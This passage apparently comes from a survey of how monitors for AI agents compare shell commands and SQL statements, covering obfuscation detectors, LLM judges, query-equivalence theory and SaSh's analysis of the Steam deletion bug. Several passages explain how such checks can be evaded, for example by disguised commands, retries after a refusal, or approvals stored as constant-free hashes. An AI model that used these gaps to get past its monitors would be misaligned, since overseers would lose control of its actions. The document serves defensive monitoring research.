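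Of the 186 disguised commands that the first version found, 148 came from legitimate activity, such as scripts that used escape characters heavily. This matters for agents because disguise alone was weak evidence of bad intent. Outrata and colleagues retrained the model to ignore harmless disguised commands, which greatly improved its alerts but changed its task to picking out disguised commands worth an analyst's time. They checked only commands that the model had flagged, so the number of disguised commands it missed is unknown.

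*SENTINEL* (Shoeb, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) describes a more recent detector, which combines a language model that processes words with a network that processes individual characters. Two further parts compare commands issued within the same hour and flag unusual ones. The character network helps because disguising a command often breaks its words into meaningless fragments. Removing that network lowered accuracy on disguised commands by 5.6 percentage points.

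Shoeb and colleagues also show that a detector can have high accuracy and still miss many malicious commands. BERT, an older language model, was 99.29% accurate on data with 15 harmless commands for every malicious one, but labelling every command harmless would have scored about 94% there. BERT caught only 58% of the malicious commands in a balanced set of 100 based on a documented hacking campaign. SENTINEL caught 94% of them but wrongly flagged 10% of the harmless ones. On 250 commands disguised in eight ways, SENTINEL was 91.2% accurate, compared with 72% for BERT.

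These are small tests, and about a quarter of the malicious commands from the hacking campaign resembled examples in the training data. SENTINEL's false alerts would also be a serious problem in a large network. It caught 81.8% of malicious commands in the ordinary data with its threshold set to flag 0.1% of harmless ones, but as with AMIDES, that 0.1% could mean tens of thousands of false alerts.

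The same contrast between patterns and language models appears in a test on agents' shell commands. *CARE* (2026) presents a monitor that checks such commands before they run, and compares it with two alternatives on 250 disguised dangerous commands. Text patterns caught 39.2%, CARE caught 90.8%, and a language model acting as judge caught 98.4%. Patterns work poorly against disguised commands, but a monitor that blocked everything would have scored 100% on this test, since all 250 commands were dangerous, so these rates alone can't show which monitor is best.

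### Does logging close to execution remove the disguise?

Uetz and colleagues argue that most disguise must be gone by the time a command is logged. The events in their study come from the core of the operating system, which records the start of a program immediately before or after it happens. By then, the system must have the program's real name and the program must receive arguments it can parse, or the command would not work. In their experience, an analyst who looks at such a record can often spot a variant quickly.

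The argument holds for any disguise that a shell removes, because a monitor at this level receives the arguments after expansion and doesn't have to predict what the shell will do.

But commands that work can still be worded differently. All 512 variants in the study appeared in records of this kind, and the rules still missed them. This is partly because Windows typically passes a program its arguments as one string, with the quotation marks still in place. On Linux, the shell removes quotation marks before the program starts, so some of the inserted characters would disappear. Synonyms and changes of order would remain on either system, because the program accepts them.

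Outrata and colleagues also found disguised commands in execution logs. Several of the programs they monitored were shells, and a shell can receive a whole script as an argument. The operating system can then run the command to start the shell with this script, but the script may still contain variables and nested commands that the shell has yet to expand. The same is true when an agent starts Python with a few lines of code.

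If that code starts other programs, each produces a new record with clearer arguments. If the code deletes a file directly, no other program starts, so a monitor would have to record system calls to detect the deletion. Logging near execution therefore removes disguise one layer at a time. The last layer may become clear only when the effect occurs, which is soon enough for a log search but often too late to block the action.

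### Command-line embeddings

An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, computed so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. A monitor could use embeddings to compare commands that have no words in common. *Living-Off-The-Land Command Detection Using Active Learning* (2021) describes an early method for command lines, which computed an embedding for each part of a command and combined these into one for the whole command. A classifier used the combined embedding as input when looking for misuse of a computer's built-in tools.

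In *CmdCaliper*, Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024) trained a model specifically to give similar commands similar embeddings. They used 28,520 pairs of similar Windows commands written by language models, pulling the embeddings of each pair together and pushing those of unrelated commands apart. The smallest version, with 30 million parameters, outperformed general text-embedding models ten times its size at finding similar commands and detecting malicious ones.

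Two commands are "similar" here if they have the same purpose. Huang and colleagues even accept commands with small syntax errors, because the purpose is still recognizable. A broken command and its corrected version can therefore count as similar, although the broken one does nothing and the corrected one might delete a file. This definition is reasonable for an analyst who wants to find related attacks, but it doesn't require similar commands to have the same effect.

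The choice of wrong answers also made the retrieval test easier. For each of 2,807 real commands, the model had to find the command's partner, written by GPT-4 Turbo, among 1,000 other commands. Huang and colleagues chose the 1,000 that were least similar in meaning, to avoid counting a good match as an error. The test therefore contained few if any of the near misses that a monitor that reuses approvals would need to distinguish, such as the same deletion with a different customer number.

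Momeni and colleagues found that, on Google's data, a simple model that counts short sequences of words detected three kinds of malicious command as well as CmdCaliper and another embedding model did. They suggest that an embedding of a long command can obscure a short, telling phrase, and that their training data was too small for the larger models. The comparison also somewhat favored familiar wordings, because the test cases came from past investigations, which can only include commands that had already been flagged.

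*PASTRAL* flags commands that are unlike any seen before, using embeddings from a language model and from the command's syntax tree. It also adds random noise to protect users' privacy. The method relies on suspicious commands being rare and varied. This is a weaker assumption for agents, because their harmless commands can also be rare and varied, as the differences between repeated runs of the same task showed.

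### Detecting a disguise and recovering the meaning

Knowing that a command is disguised doesn't reveal what it does. A monitor that only detects disguise can refuse the command or ask for a plainer one. To decide whether the command falls under a prohibition on deleting customer records, the monitor has to determine what the command would do.

Recovering the meaning is harder, and success depends on the type of disguise. *Benchmarking Large Language Models for IoC Recovery under Adversarial Code Obfuscation* (2026) tested whether language models could find indicators of an attack, such as network addresses, in increasingly disguised code. Most models did well against simple encoding, renamed variables or irrelevant extra code. None succeeded when the code combined encryption with restructuring, but some of the failures were "Don't Know" answers, which don't mislead a monitor the way a confident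 wrong answer would.

*Can LLMs Deobfuscate Binary Code?* (2026) tested how well models could reconstruct disguised programs that had been compiled into machine code. With the mildest disguise, the best model scored about 78% on a measure of how well its reconstruction preserved the original meaning. As the disguise became heavier, the reconstructions resembled the original text much less, but the meaning held up relatively well. That is encouraging for monitoring, which depends on what a command does and not on its original wording. But a mostly correct reconstruction can still have the wrong file name, which may be the only detail that matters to a monitor. The models included DeepSeek-R1, from early 2025, and newer ones may do considerably better.

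*Raconteur* (2025) uses a language model to explain what an ordinary shell command does, then matches the explanation with a standard catalog of attack techniques to identify a likely intention. Separating these steps helps because the same behavior can serve different purposes. For example, an administrator and an intruder may both list the accounts on a computer, and an accurate explanation of the command would be the same for both.

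### Language models as judges of equivalence

A monitor could instead ask a language model whether two actions are the same. *Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency* tests this most directly, using GPT-4.1. Two calls count as functionally equivalent if they entail each other, incompatible if they contradict each other, and neutral if the case is unclear.

| Pairs of tool calls | Number of pairs | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
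|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same tool, same arguments | 1,602 | 97.6% | 0.1% | 2.3% |
| Same tool, different arguments | 343 | 6.1% | 0% | 93.9% |
| Different tools | 695 | 0% | 0% | 100% |

A program sorted the pairs into these three groups by comparing the tools and arguments. The published results include no separate group of equivalent calls made through different tools, which would be the most useful test for a monitor. The model labeled none of the 695 pairs as entailment, which was correct if none were equivalent but means it missed any that were.

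A program that compared only tool names would have labelled all 695 pairs the same way. GPT-4.1 also seems to have relied on a similar shortcut. It never labelled calls to different tools as neutral, although such calls are often unrelated, such as a flight search and a calendar entry. In another example, one agent books a hotel and then a flight, and another books the flight and then the hotel. A step-by-step comparison would treat their bookings as contradictions, even though both agents finish with the same confirmation.

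The most informative pairs may be the 6.1% with the same tool and different arguments that GPT-4.1 labelled as equivalent, about 21 pairs. In these, the model accepted a difference in wording, which a simple text comparison can't do. But no separate check shows how many of these labels were right. People checked only 30 pairs across all the labels and agreed with the model on 29.

Other language models agreed with GPT-4.1 on 95% to 98% of sampled pairs, so the labels are unlikely to be a quirk of one model. However, the models could also agree because they share a shortcut. Demirkiran and Ernstberger's test provides stronger evidence that good models can judge an action regardless of the tool used. Rewriting tool calls as Python or shell commands hardly affected leading models' safety judgments, but those models judged the harm of single actions and did not compare pairs.

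The question put to the judge also matters. *LLM-Supported Natural Language to Bash Translation* (2025) gives a language model a task, a correct shell command and a second command, and asks whether the second accomplishes the task. In another version, the model also receives the output of both commands. The correct answer would be yes even if the second command also deleted an unrelated file. The judge is therefore testing whether the second command's effects include the intended ones, although the instructions are meant to determine whether the two commands are equivalent. This test suits a prohibition, but using it for an approval would let extra effects through.

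A command's output gives the judge evidence about what happened in one state, but many commands that change files print nothing. Westenfelder, in a thesis with the same title, calls earlier methods of determining whether shell commands are equivalent unreliable, and provides 600 manually verified instruction-command pairs that help test whether a model can write a correct command. A test of equivalence judgments would also need pairs of commands that look alike but differ in effect, and pairs that look different but have the same effect.

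### From company networks to agents

Of the findings from malware detection, the weakness of text patterns applies most directly to AI agents, as both the CARE test and the study of agents' denylists showed. A company that copied its detection rules into an agent's denylist would also copy the gaps in those rules.

The base-rate problem also applies to agents, though the numbers will differ. If one tool call in 10,000 were dangerous (an invented figure), only about one block in 50 would be justified at the error rates Anthropic reported for the early version of Claude Code's classifier. This may still be acceptable, because a blocked agent can often find another way to do its work, whereas a false alert in a company network takes up an analyst's time.

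Monitors for agents have some advantages over network detectors. Momeni and colleagues ruled out large language models because none could process their volume of events at a reasonable cost. An agent makes far fewer calls, so a language model can examine each one. The monitor can also use context such as the user's request, whereas a SIEM system often has only the command line. A monitor can also require agents to use plain commands, which a company can't require of intruders.

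Uetz and colleagues think it would be hard to write a command that AMIDES mistakes for a harmless one, partly because an intruder has only one chance before an alert goes out. An agent can usually reword a refused command and try again, so unless the monitor limits retries, one that detects 70% of single commands could be much less likely to block all of ten attempts.

The trained detectors are unlikely to transfer to AI agents without new data. AMIDES, CmdCaliper and SENTINEL were all trained on Windows commands, while many coding agents work in Linux shells. Shoeb and colleagues know of no labelled collection of Linux attack commands as detailed as the one for Windows. The detectors also don't recognize when an SQL statement and an API request delete the same customer record, because they compare command lines, not the effects of different tools.

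## When two SQL statements are equivalent

A monitor has a better starting point for comparing SQL statements than for comparing shell commands. SQL has a precise grammar, and database researchers have studied when two queries return the same answer since the 1970s. They study this because a database that replaces a slow query with a faster one must not change the result. But most of this research covers statements that only read data, and a monitor also has to compare statements that change it.

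### How PostgreSQL groups statements

Databases already group similar statements. PostgreSQL's optional *pg_stat_statements* module helps administrators find slow statements by recording how often the statements in each group ran, how long they took, and how many rows they returned or changed. To group statements, the module hashes the tree that the database produces after parsing a statement and working out which tables and functions the names refer to. The hash ignores constants. In an example from the PostgreSQL developer Michael Paquier, `SELECT 1;` and `SELECT 2;` have the same hash.

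Because the module works from the tree, spacing makes no difference. The module can also distinguish statements that have the same text but different meanings. A PostgreSQL setting called the search path determines which table a plain name such as `customers` refers to, so two users running the same text can read different tables.

As a test of equivalence, however, the module makes both kinds of error.

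| Two statements | Same group? | Same effect? |
|---|---|---|
| `SELECT c.name FROM customers c` and `SELECT k.name FROM customers k` | No | Yes |
| `DELETE FROM customers WHERE id = 4711` and the same with `4712` | Yes | No |
| `DELETE FROM customers WHERE id > 9000` and the same with `0` | Yes | No |
| `DELETE FROM customers WHERE id IN (4711, 4712)` and the same with a longer list | Yes | No |

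The first pair is a missed match because the table has a different temporary name. The false matches all come from ignoring constants. Ignoring them is sensible for an administrator checking whether deletions by customer number are slow, but constants often determine which rows a statement affects. If a monitor saved approvals as these hashes, an agent with approval to delete two customers could delete two thousand. A monitor could include the constants in its own hash, but it would then treat `id > 4711` and `id >= 4712` as different, even though they select the same customers if all customer numbers are whole numbers.

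The grouping also changes between versions. In an older version of PostgreSQL, two identical queries count as different if someone deleted and recreated the table between them. In a newer version they may count as the same, although the new table could hold different data. The module is also a poor audit log because by default it tracks 5,000 distinct statements and discards the least-used ones when it needs space, so the record of a single unusual deletion might be among the first it discards.

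### The same answer on every database

Two queries are equivalent if they return the same answer on every database that has the required tables and obeys their constraints, such as a rule that no two customers have the same customer number. One query is contained in another if, on every such database, each row of its answer also appears in the other's answer, so two queries are equivalent when each is contained in the other.

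No program can try every possible database, because there are infinitely many. For conjunctive queries, a much simpler test is enough. A conjunctive query combines rows from one or more tables and keeps the combinations that satisfy every equality in a list. It has no OR, no NOT and no totals. "Find the customers who ordered product 12" is a conjunctive query, as are many everyday lookups.

Suppose a table records which customers referred which others, and R(x, y) means "x referred y". Each query below returns every x for which some values of the other variables meet the query's conditions, and lists each x only once.

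| Query | Conditions | Customers it returns |
|---|---|---|
| A | R(x, y) | Those who referred somebody |
| B | R(x, y) and R(x, z) | Those who referred y and z, who may be the same person |
| C | R(x, y) and R(y, z) | Those who referred somebody who referred somebody |

In SQL, B joins the table to itself:

`SELECT DISTINCT r.referrer FROM referrals r, referrals s WHERE r.referrer = s.referrer`

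Ashok Chandra and Philip Merlin published the test in 1977. Query A is contained in query B exactly when B's variables can be replaced with A's variables or constants so that every condition of B becomes a condition of A, with x and constants such as 4711 left unchanged. Replacing z with y turns both of B's conditions into R(x, y), which is A's only condition, so A is contained in B. A's condition already appears in B, so B is also contained in A. The two queries are therefore equivalent, and B's second condition is redundant.

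Query C is not equivalent to A. Since x must remain x, C's condition R(x, y) can only become A's condition R(x, y), so y remains y. C's other condition, R(y, z), would have to become a condition of A that starts with y, but A has none, so A is not contained in C. C is contained in A, however, because A's condition appears in C.

To see why the test works, suppose a replacement exists and A returns some customer. The values that satisfy A's conditions also satisfy B's conditions after the replacement, so B returns that customer too. Conversely, suppose A is contained in B. We can treat A's conditions as the rows of a tiny database, with A's variables as the data. A returns x on this database, so B must too, and the values B's variables take when B returns x give the replacement.

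If there is no replacement, the tiny database shows the difference. For A and C, it might contain only the row "Ana referred Ben". A then returns Ana, and C returns nothing.

### How difficult equivalence is

Finding a replacement can take many attempts. If each query has five conditions, there are at most 5^5, or 3,125, ways to match the conditions of one with those of the other. With twenty conditions each, there are up to about 10^26. The problem is NP-complete, so a program can check a proposed replacement quickly, but nobody knows a method that finds one quickly in every case. The difficulty depends on the size of the queries, not the size of the database, so it should rarely be an obstacle for the short queries agents often write.

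So far, each answer has appeared only once, but SQL normally keeps duplicates unless the query contains `DISTINCT`. If Ana referred three people, then A without `DISTINCT` returns Ana three times and B returns her nine times, once for each combination of y and z, so the two queries are no longer equivalent. When duplicates count, conjunctive queries are equivalent only if they are identical apart from the names of their variables and the order of their conditions. Checking this is as hard as graph isomorphism, the problem of deciding whether two networks have the same structure.

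*Containment of Conjunctive Queries with Negative Information over Semirings* (Badia, Noguera and colleagues, 2026) summarizes what is known about these and several richer classes. The table adds full relational algebra, which consists of SQL's basic operations, including finding rows that are in one database table but not another.

| Queries | Problem | Duplicates removed | Duplicates count |
|---|---|---|---|
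| Conjunctive | Equivalence | NP-complete | As hard as graph isomorphism |
| Conjunctive | Containment | NP-complete | Open |
| Several conjunctive queries combined with OR | Equivalence | NP-complete | As hard as graph isomorphism |
| Several conjunctive queries combined with OR | Containment | NP-complete | Undecidable |
| Conjunctive with "not equal" conditions | Equivalence | Decidable | Decidable |
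| Conjunctive with "not equal" conditions | Containment | Decidable | Undecidable |
| Full relational algebra | Either | Undecidable | Undecidable |

The open problem is whether any algorithm can decide if one conjunctive query ever returns a row more often than another. *Bag Semantics Query Containment* (Marcinkowski and Ostropolski-Nalewaja, 2025) notes that researchers had tried to settle this for over 30 years, and it comes very close to proving the problem undecidable. If the first query's count is multiplied by any fixed factor above 1, such as 1.001, and certain trivial databases are left out, no algorithm can decide whether the result ever exceeds the second query's count. Without the factor, the problem was still open in October 2026, according to Badia and colleagues.

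This gap probably matters little for oversight, since few rules depend on how often a query repeats a row. It matters more that no algorithm can decide whether any two queries in full relational algebra are equivalent. Such queries can express any first-order statement about a database, and Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950 that no algorithm can decide, for every first-order statement, whether some finite database makes it true. An algorithm for equivalence could do this by checking whether the statement's query is equivalent to one that never returns any rows.

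### Provers

Practical tools get around undecidability by giving up on some pairs. A prover reports that two queries are equivalent only when it has found a proof. At Microsoft, Narasayya and Chaudhuri, in *Leveraging Query Optimizers to Verify the Soundness of LLM-based Query Rewrites*, built one from the planner in SQL Server, the company's database. It works in four steps:

1. The planner already has rules that turn a query into an equivalent one, for example by joining the tables in a different order.
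2. For each of the two queries, the prover has the planner apply its rules and store all the versions it reaches in a compact form.
3. If the two collections have a version in common, the queries are equivalent, because every rule preserves the result.
4. Otherwise the prover returns "unknown".

This resembles normalization by rewriting rules, but the rules only have to turn the two queries into some common form, which doesn't have to be a unique final form.

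Narasayya and Chaudhuri tested the prover on queries that GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5 had rewritten to run faster. They discarded the roughly 32% of rewrites that returned different results from the original on the test database. The prover certified 37% of the remaining rewrites, which numbered more than 3,100, as equivalent. A typical check took about 1.2 seconds, which is fast enough for many uses in a monitor.

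The 37% is an average over very different tasks. The prover certified 95% of the results when the models only had to add hints about how the database should run a query, but 8% when they could rewrite the query freely. An agent that words the same query differently between runs may be closer to the free rewrites. Other provers did worse on these queries, and one of them, QED, certified none of the rewrites of real customers' queries.

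*Few Rows Tell Them Apart*, a theoretical paper from September 2026, slightly misreports the same study. It says that roughly a third of over 3,100 rewrites of production queries changed the results. The 3,100 are the rewrites left after the researchers discarded the third that changed the results, so the total was probably around 4,500. About two-thirds of the 3,100 also came from public benchmarks rather than production.

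The share of incorrect rewrites may be higher than 32%, because two queries can return the same results on one database and different results on another. But both models are now old, and newer ones may make fewer mistakes.

*Verified LLM-Based Query Rewriting for Microsoft SQL Server* (Lee, Dutt and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that asks a language model for faster versions of a query and skips any version that the prover can't certify as equivalent to the original. In one example, the tool called the model five times, ran only two of the rewritten queries, and found one that took 98% less time than the original. A monitor could similarly reuse an approval only when the prover certifies that a new statement is equivalent to the approved one.

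### Bounded checkers

A bounded checker looks for a small database on which two queries differ. He, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *VeriEQL*, describe one that works as follows:

1. It sets up at most N rows per table, starting with N = 1. The values in these rows are unknowns, and any row may be absent.
2. It writes the table constraints, the two queries, and the claim that their answers differ as one logical formula.
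3. A solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a formula, tries to make it true.
4. If it succeeds, the values form a database on which the queries differ. If no such values exist, the queries agree on every database with at most N rows per table, and the checker moves on to N + 1.

The checker stops when it finds a difference or reaches its time limit, which was ten minutes in the experiments by He and colleagues. They tested it on 23,994 pairs of queries from LeetCode, a website for practicing programming. Each pair contained a user's accepted solution and a solution known to be correct. The checker found a difference in 3,586 pairs, which means that many accepted solutions were wrong.

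In two of these pairs, a bug in MySQL made it return the same answer for both queries, which at first suggested that the checker had made a mistake. Like shells, databases do not always follow their own rules, and a proof of equivalence does not cover such bugs.

Whether two statements are equivalent also depends on the tables' constraints. When He and colleagues left the constraints out, the checker reported 11,390 differences on LeetCode, but only 2,754 were genuine. The others appeared only on databases that violated the constraints. A monitor therefore needs the table definitions as well as the text of the two statements.

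If the checker finds no difference, the queries may still differ on a larger database. The checker reached five rows per table for 71% of the LeetCode pairs that passed, and 100 rows for only 3%. *Few Rows Tell Them Apart* warns that people trust such results too much, and notes that a fifth of the pairs that passed in one of the test suites were not equivalent.

That fifth is 7 of 34 pairs from earlier research papers. Two of the seven differ only on databases with more than 1,000 rows, because the queries ask for groups of more than 1,000 flights. He and colleagues also examined 50 of the LeetCode pairs that passed and found all 50 equivalent. The fifth is therefore a poor estimate of how often the checker misses a difference in ordinary queries, where most mistakes show up in a few rows. But a check that stops at five rows offers little protection against an agent that looks for differences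 the check would miss.

### How many rows are enough

The search would prove equivalence if the checker knew in advance how many rows it had to try. *Few Rows Tell Them Apart* (2026) provides such a limit for conjunctive queries that remove duplicates at some stages and keep them at others. It starts with two queries for the names of VIP customers:

- **Names without repeats:** `SELECT DISTINCT name FROM Customer WHERE type='vip'`
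- **One name per customer:** `SELECT name FROM (SELECT DISTINCT cid, name FROM Customer WHERE type='vip') D`

The inner part of the longer query lists each combination of customer number (`cid`) and name once. The outer part then drops the number and keeps every name, including duplicates.

| VIP customers in the table | Names without repeats | One name per customer |
|---|---|---|
| 4711 Ana | Ana | Ana |
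| 4711 Ana, 4712 Ben | Ana, Ben | Ana, Ben |
| 4711 Ana, 4712 Ana | Ana | Ana, Ana |

No table with a single row can reveal the difference. For queries that remove all duplicates, or keep all of them, one row would have been enough, because each query refers to only one table and does so once. Mixing the two requires a larger limit, which the paper proves to be

`2^w × |Q|`

rows in total. Here |Q| is the number of times the query refers to a table, taking the larger number if the two queries differ. A counting variable is one that does not appear in the answer but affects how often an answer is repeated, such as the customer number in the longer query. The width w is the largest number of counting variables in any single reference to a table. In the example, w and |Q| are both 1, so the limit is two rows, which is exactly what the difference requires.

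The proof extends the tiny database from the Chandra–Merlin test. If the queries differ even when we ignore duplicates, that test already gives a small database on which they differ. The remaining case is queries that differ only in how often they repeat an answer.

1. Build a database from the conditions of one of the queries, but give its first counting variable N₁ different values, its second N₂, and so on.
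2. The number of times each query returns a particular answer is then a polynomial in N₁, N₂ and the rest. With N VIP customers called Ana, for example, one query returns "Ana" once and the other returns it N times, so the difference is N − 1.
3. If the queries are not equivalent, then for a suitable choice of the starting query, the difference contains the product of all these numbers as a term of the highest degree.
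4. A theorem by the mathematician Noga Alon guarantees that such a polynomial is nonzero for some choice in which every number is 1 or 2. In the example, N − 1 is zero for N = 1 but not for N = 2.
5. Each counting variable therefore needs at most two values. A table reference with w counting variables produces at most 2^w rows, and |Q| references produce at most 2^w × |Q|.

The limit grows quickly with w, but merging the columns that neither query uses into one can lower it. In the paper's example of a query that joins orders, items and products, the limit falls from 192 rows to 24. Declaring keys, which are columns that identify each row, can lower it further. The limit is often higher than necessary. For one pair of queries it is 16 rows, although three are enough to show the difference.

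For the classes of queries that the theorem covers, two queries are equivalent if a checker searches every database up to this limit and finds no difference. The theorem covers some comparisons with constants, such as `price < 5`, but not totals, so the two pairs of flight queries that need over 1,000 rows do not contradict it. Some queries with keys, and many that compare two columns, also remain open.

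### Statements that change data

These methods compare query results, but a simple deletion can be reduced to a query. `DELETE FROM customers WHERE id = 4711` removes the rows that `SELECT * FROM customers WHERE id = 4711` returns. If deleting a row has no other effects, two deletions from the same table have the same effect exactly when their corresponding queries are equivalent. Likewise, checking whether one query contains the other corresponds to the inclusion test for prohibitions.

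Containment is too strict a test for some prohibitions, though, such as a ban on deleting customer 4711. The query for customer 4711 is not contained in the query for VIPs, because on some databases the customer is not a VIP. But if the customer is a VIP today, the monitor should block a statement that deletes all VIPs. It can check by running the query for VIPs just before the deletion and looking for 4711 in the result, as long as nobody changes the data in between.

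For an update, the monitor has to compare the new values as well as the rows that change. Sequences of statements are even harder to compare, because each statement starts from the state the previous one left. He et al. mention an earlier tool, Mediator, that compares whole database applications, even if they store their data in different tables, but it supports only a small part of SQL.

A **trigger** is code that a database runs automatically when a table changes. An agent could correct a customer's address by updating the row, or by deleting the row and inserting a corrected one. Both methods produce the same customer table. But if a trigger cancels a customer's subscription whenever that customer's row is deleted, only the second method cancels the subscription.

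**Stored procedures** are programs stored in the database under a name. A statement that calls one may contain only the procedure's name and a customer number, so the monitor has to look up the code to find out what the call does. Many databases allow loops and conditions in this code, which makes equivalence undecidable in general again. In PostgreSQL, even a statement that starts with `SELECT` can change data if it calls a function that does so. By default, pg_stat_statements counts only statements that clients send directly, not those run inside functions, although an administrator can change this.

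Permissions can also make equivalent queries behave differently. Suppose an agent has permission to read a view that lists VIP customers, but not the underlying customer table. A query on the view and a query on the table may return the same rows on every database, but the query on the table fails when this agent runs it. Some databases can also hide rows from some users, so the same query may return different results for different agents. An approval for a query should therefore record which account will run the query.

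### Equal answers from different columns

Equivalent queries may also read different data. Suppose every customer must have a tax number. The following two queries then return the same answer on every permitted database:

- `SELECT name FROM customers`
- `SELECT name FROM customers WHERE tax_number IS NOT NULL`

The second query filters rows by tax number, although the filter never removes any. A rule against reading tax numbers would block only the second query, while a rule against revealing them would allow both, since the result reveals nothing about them. The rule against reading is easier to enforce because the monitor only has to list the columns a query uses, but it also blocks some harmless queries.

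Containment is misleading for confidentiality, because a query contained in an approved query can still reveal something the approved query doesn't. In the referral example, query A finds everyone who referred somebody, and query C finds customers who referred somebody who referred somebody. Every customer in C's answer is also in A's, but only C's answer shows which of them started a longer chain of referrals. A monitor that treated an approval for A as covering C would miss this disclosure.

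## Predicting the effects of shell commands

A shell command gets most of its meaning from the programs it starts, unlike an SQL statement, whose meaning comes mostly from the language (`DELETE` always deletes rows). The shell expands the command's text into a list of arguments and passes the list to a program such as `wc`, which counts lines, or `rm`, which deletes files. The shell's own rules don't distinguish the two. To compare commands by their effects, a monitor therefore needs information about both how the shell works and what each program does with its arguments. It usually can't get the information about programs from their code, because they come from many developers, are written in many languages, and are often available only as machine code.

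One remedy is to give the monitor a command specification, a machine-readable statement of what a command needs and what it changes. Among recent research tools, SaSh uses these specifications to predict what a shell script will do, and Caruca generates them automatically.

### The Steam updater

The Steam script that wiped hard drives came to light in January 2015, when Linux users reported that it had deleted all their files. The cause was two of its 450 lines:

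- `STEAMROOT="$(cd "${0%/*}" && echo $PWD)"`
- `rm -rf "$STEAMROOT/"*`

The first line is supposed to find Steam's directory, and the second, more than 340 lines later, is supposed to empty it before a new installation. The variable `$0` holds the path used to start the script, such as `/opt/steam/update.sh`. The code `%/*` removes the last slash and everything after it, which leaves `/opt/steam`. The script changes to that directory with `cd`, and if this succeeds, `echo $PWD` prints the directory's full path, which becomes the value of `STEAMROOT`.

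Now suppose someone runs the script from its own directory, so that `$0` is just `update.sh`. That name has no slash, so the shell cuts nothing off, and `cd` fails because `update.sh` is a file, not a directory. The `&&` then skips the `echo`, which leaves `STEAMROOT` empty. In the second line, only the slash and the asterisk remain, and together they match everything in the top directory of the file system. The script deletes every file that the user has permission to delete.

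GamingOnLinux's *steam has a rather silly bug and it can remove your files* (2015) shows that a programmer had written the comment "Scary!" above the deletion command. Valve, the company behind Steam, said the bug had affected a "handful of users" and that it had not managed to reproduce the problem, according to TechRadar's *Valve investigating Steam bug that could evaporate your entire hard drive*.

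### How SaSh finds the error

*Ahead-of-time Analysis of Shell Program Effects* (Lazarek, Lamprou et al., SOSP 2026) uses the Steam script to explain a tool called SaSh. SaSh simulates the script without running it, using placeholders for everything unknown, a technique called symbolic execution.

1. **Unknown inputs.** SaSh gives each unknown, such as the user's home directory, a symbolic value, which is a placeholder that can stand for any text. It also sets up a model of the file system that records whether each path is a file, a directory, deleted or unknown.
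2. **Branches.** SaSh goes through the script according to the shell's rules. At the `&&`, it follows two branches. In one, `cd` succeeds and `STEAMROOT` is the current directory, whose name is unknown. In the other, `cd` fails and `STEAMROOT` is empty.
3. **Expansion.** SaSh can't list every text that a word might expand to, so it keeps only the known beginning, the known end, and the number of separate arguments that could result. For `rm $1/usr`, it records that the text ends in `/usr` and might split into several arguments. If `$1` ends in a space, one of those arguments is the system directory `/usr`.
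4. **Specifications.** At the deletion, SaSh looks up the specification of `rm` with these options. It states that the arguments must be files or directories and that they no longer exist afterwards. SaSh marks them as deleted in its model, so it can also detect a later command that tries to read one of them.
5. **The solver.** SaSh has a rule that a script must not delete critical paths, such as the top directory or the users' home directories. On each branch, a solver looks for values of the unknowns that satisfy the rule. If there are none, SaSh reports an error.

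If `cd` fails, the script deletes everything in the top directory regardless of any unknown values, so SaSh warns that an empty `STEAMROOT` would cause the deletion. If `cd` succeeds, the directory is unknown and could be a harmless one, so SaSh gives no warning.

The number of branches grows quickly in a long script, and the full updater has 83 branching points before the deletion. SaSh therefore starts with a quick pass that follows only one side of each branch, the side with more potentially destructive commands. It found the Steam error in 4.8 seconds. In an installer script for the operating system Debian, it reduced the search from over an hour to less than 30 seconds.

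### The repaired script

A simple fix is to run the deletion only if the variable is not empty, using `if [ "$STEAMROOT" != "" ]`. On the branch where `cd` fails, the variable is empty, so SaSh never reaches the deletion and gives no warning.

Over 60% of popular shell projects on GitHub use ShellCheck, which compares scripts with a list of suspicious patterns. One pattern is deleting a path that consists of a variable followed by a slash. ShellCheck's *SC2115*, the documentation for this pattern, uses the Steam line as its example, recommends a notation that makes the command fail if the variable is empty, and lists no exceptions. ShellCheck gives the same warning for the faulty script and the repaired one because the deletion line is identical in both. The 2015 version warned about neither because ShellCheck's developers added the pattern only after the disaster.

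Lazarek and colleagues slightly overstate the repair's safety when they call it safe in every environment. If somebody kept the script in the root directory and started it there as `./update.sh`, `STEAMROOT` would be `/`, which is not empty, so the deletion would go ahead. SaSh doesn't warn about this case because the directory could also be harmless.

An earlier proposal, *From Ahead-of- to Just-in-Time and Back Again* (Lazarek, Jung and colleagues, 2025), avoids the problem by checking that the full path is not `/` before deleting anything. It also shows that if a programmer leaves out the exclamation mark in `!=`, the script deletes files only when the path is `/`, which is the case the check was meant to prevent. ShellCheck did not recognize the first version as safe or the second as wrong.

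### What the tests measured

Lazarek and colleagues collected 61 real scripts with 116 documented errors, along with the repaired versions. They also reworded 19 of the scripts without changing what the scripts do. These 19 contained all the errors that ShellCheck could find.

| Test | SaSh | ShellCheck |
|---|---|---|
| Errors found in the original scripts | 115 of 116 | 42 of 116 |
| Errors found in the reworded scripts | 42 of 42 | 0 of 42 |
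| Warnings that remained after the repair | 0 of 115 | 7 of 42 |

SaSh found 97 of the errors within one second and the rest of the 115 within a minute. The comparison favored ShellCheck in one way, by counting any warning related to an error, even if the warning didn't describe the error correctly. The reworded scripts were less favorable to it, since they were written to show how easily a pattern fails. ShellCheck's zero on them is therefore unsurprising, but SaSh's 42 is good evidence that SaSh depends little on wording.

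SaSh would probably do worse on new scripts than its 115 out of 116, because Lazarek and colleagues derived the eight kinds of error it looks for from a review of the same scripts. Two scripts account for 30 of the 116 errors, 18 of them in a database backup script whose author had used the wrong symbol for comments. Only some of the errors destroy anything, while others make a command fail or a loop run forever.

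The absence of false positives, too, shows only that the warning about an error disappeared once somebody had repaired the error. It doesn't show that SaSh rarely gives needless warnings about ordinary scripts. Lazarek and colleagues could have tested this on their 119 correct scripts, but they report only how long the analysis took. It finished within a second for 77 of them and within a minute for 110, while three were still running after an hour.

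Better evidence comes from scripts that nobody had collected for the purpose. SaSh found 70 previously unknown errors in 44 open-source projects, including the machine-learning library PyTorch. Maintainers had accepted 27 repairs by the time of the paper. Lazarek and colleagues confirmed each error by hand but don't report how many warnings they rejected.

### Favorable conditions

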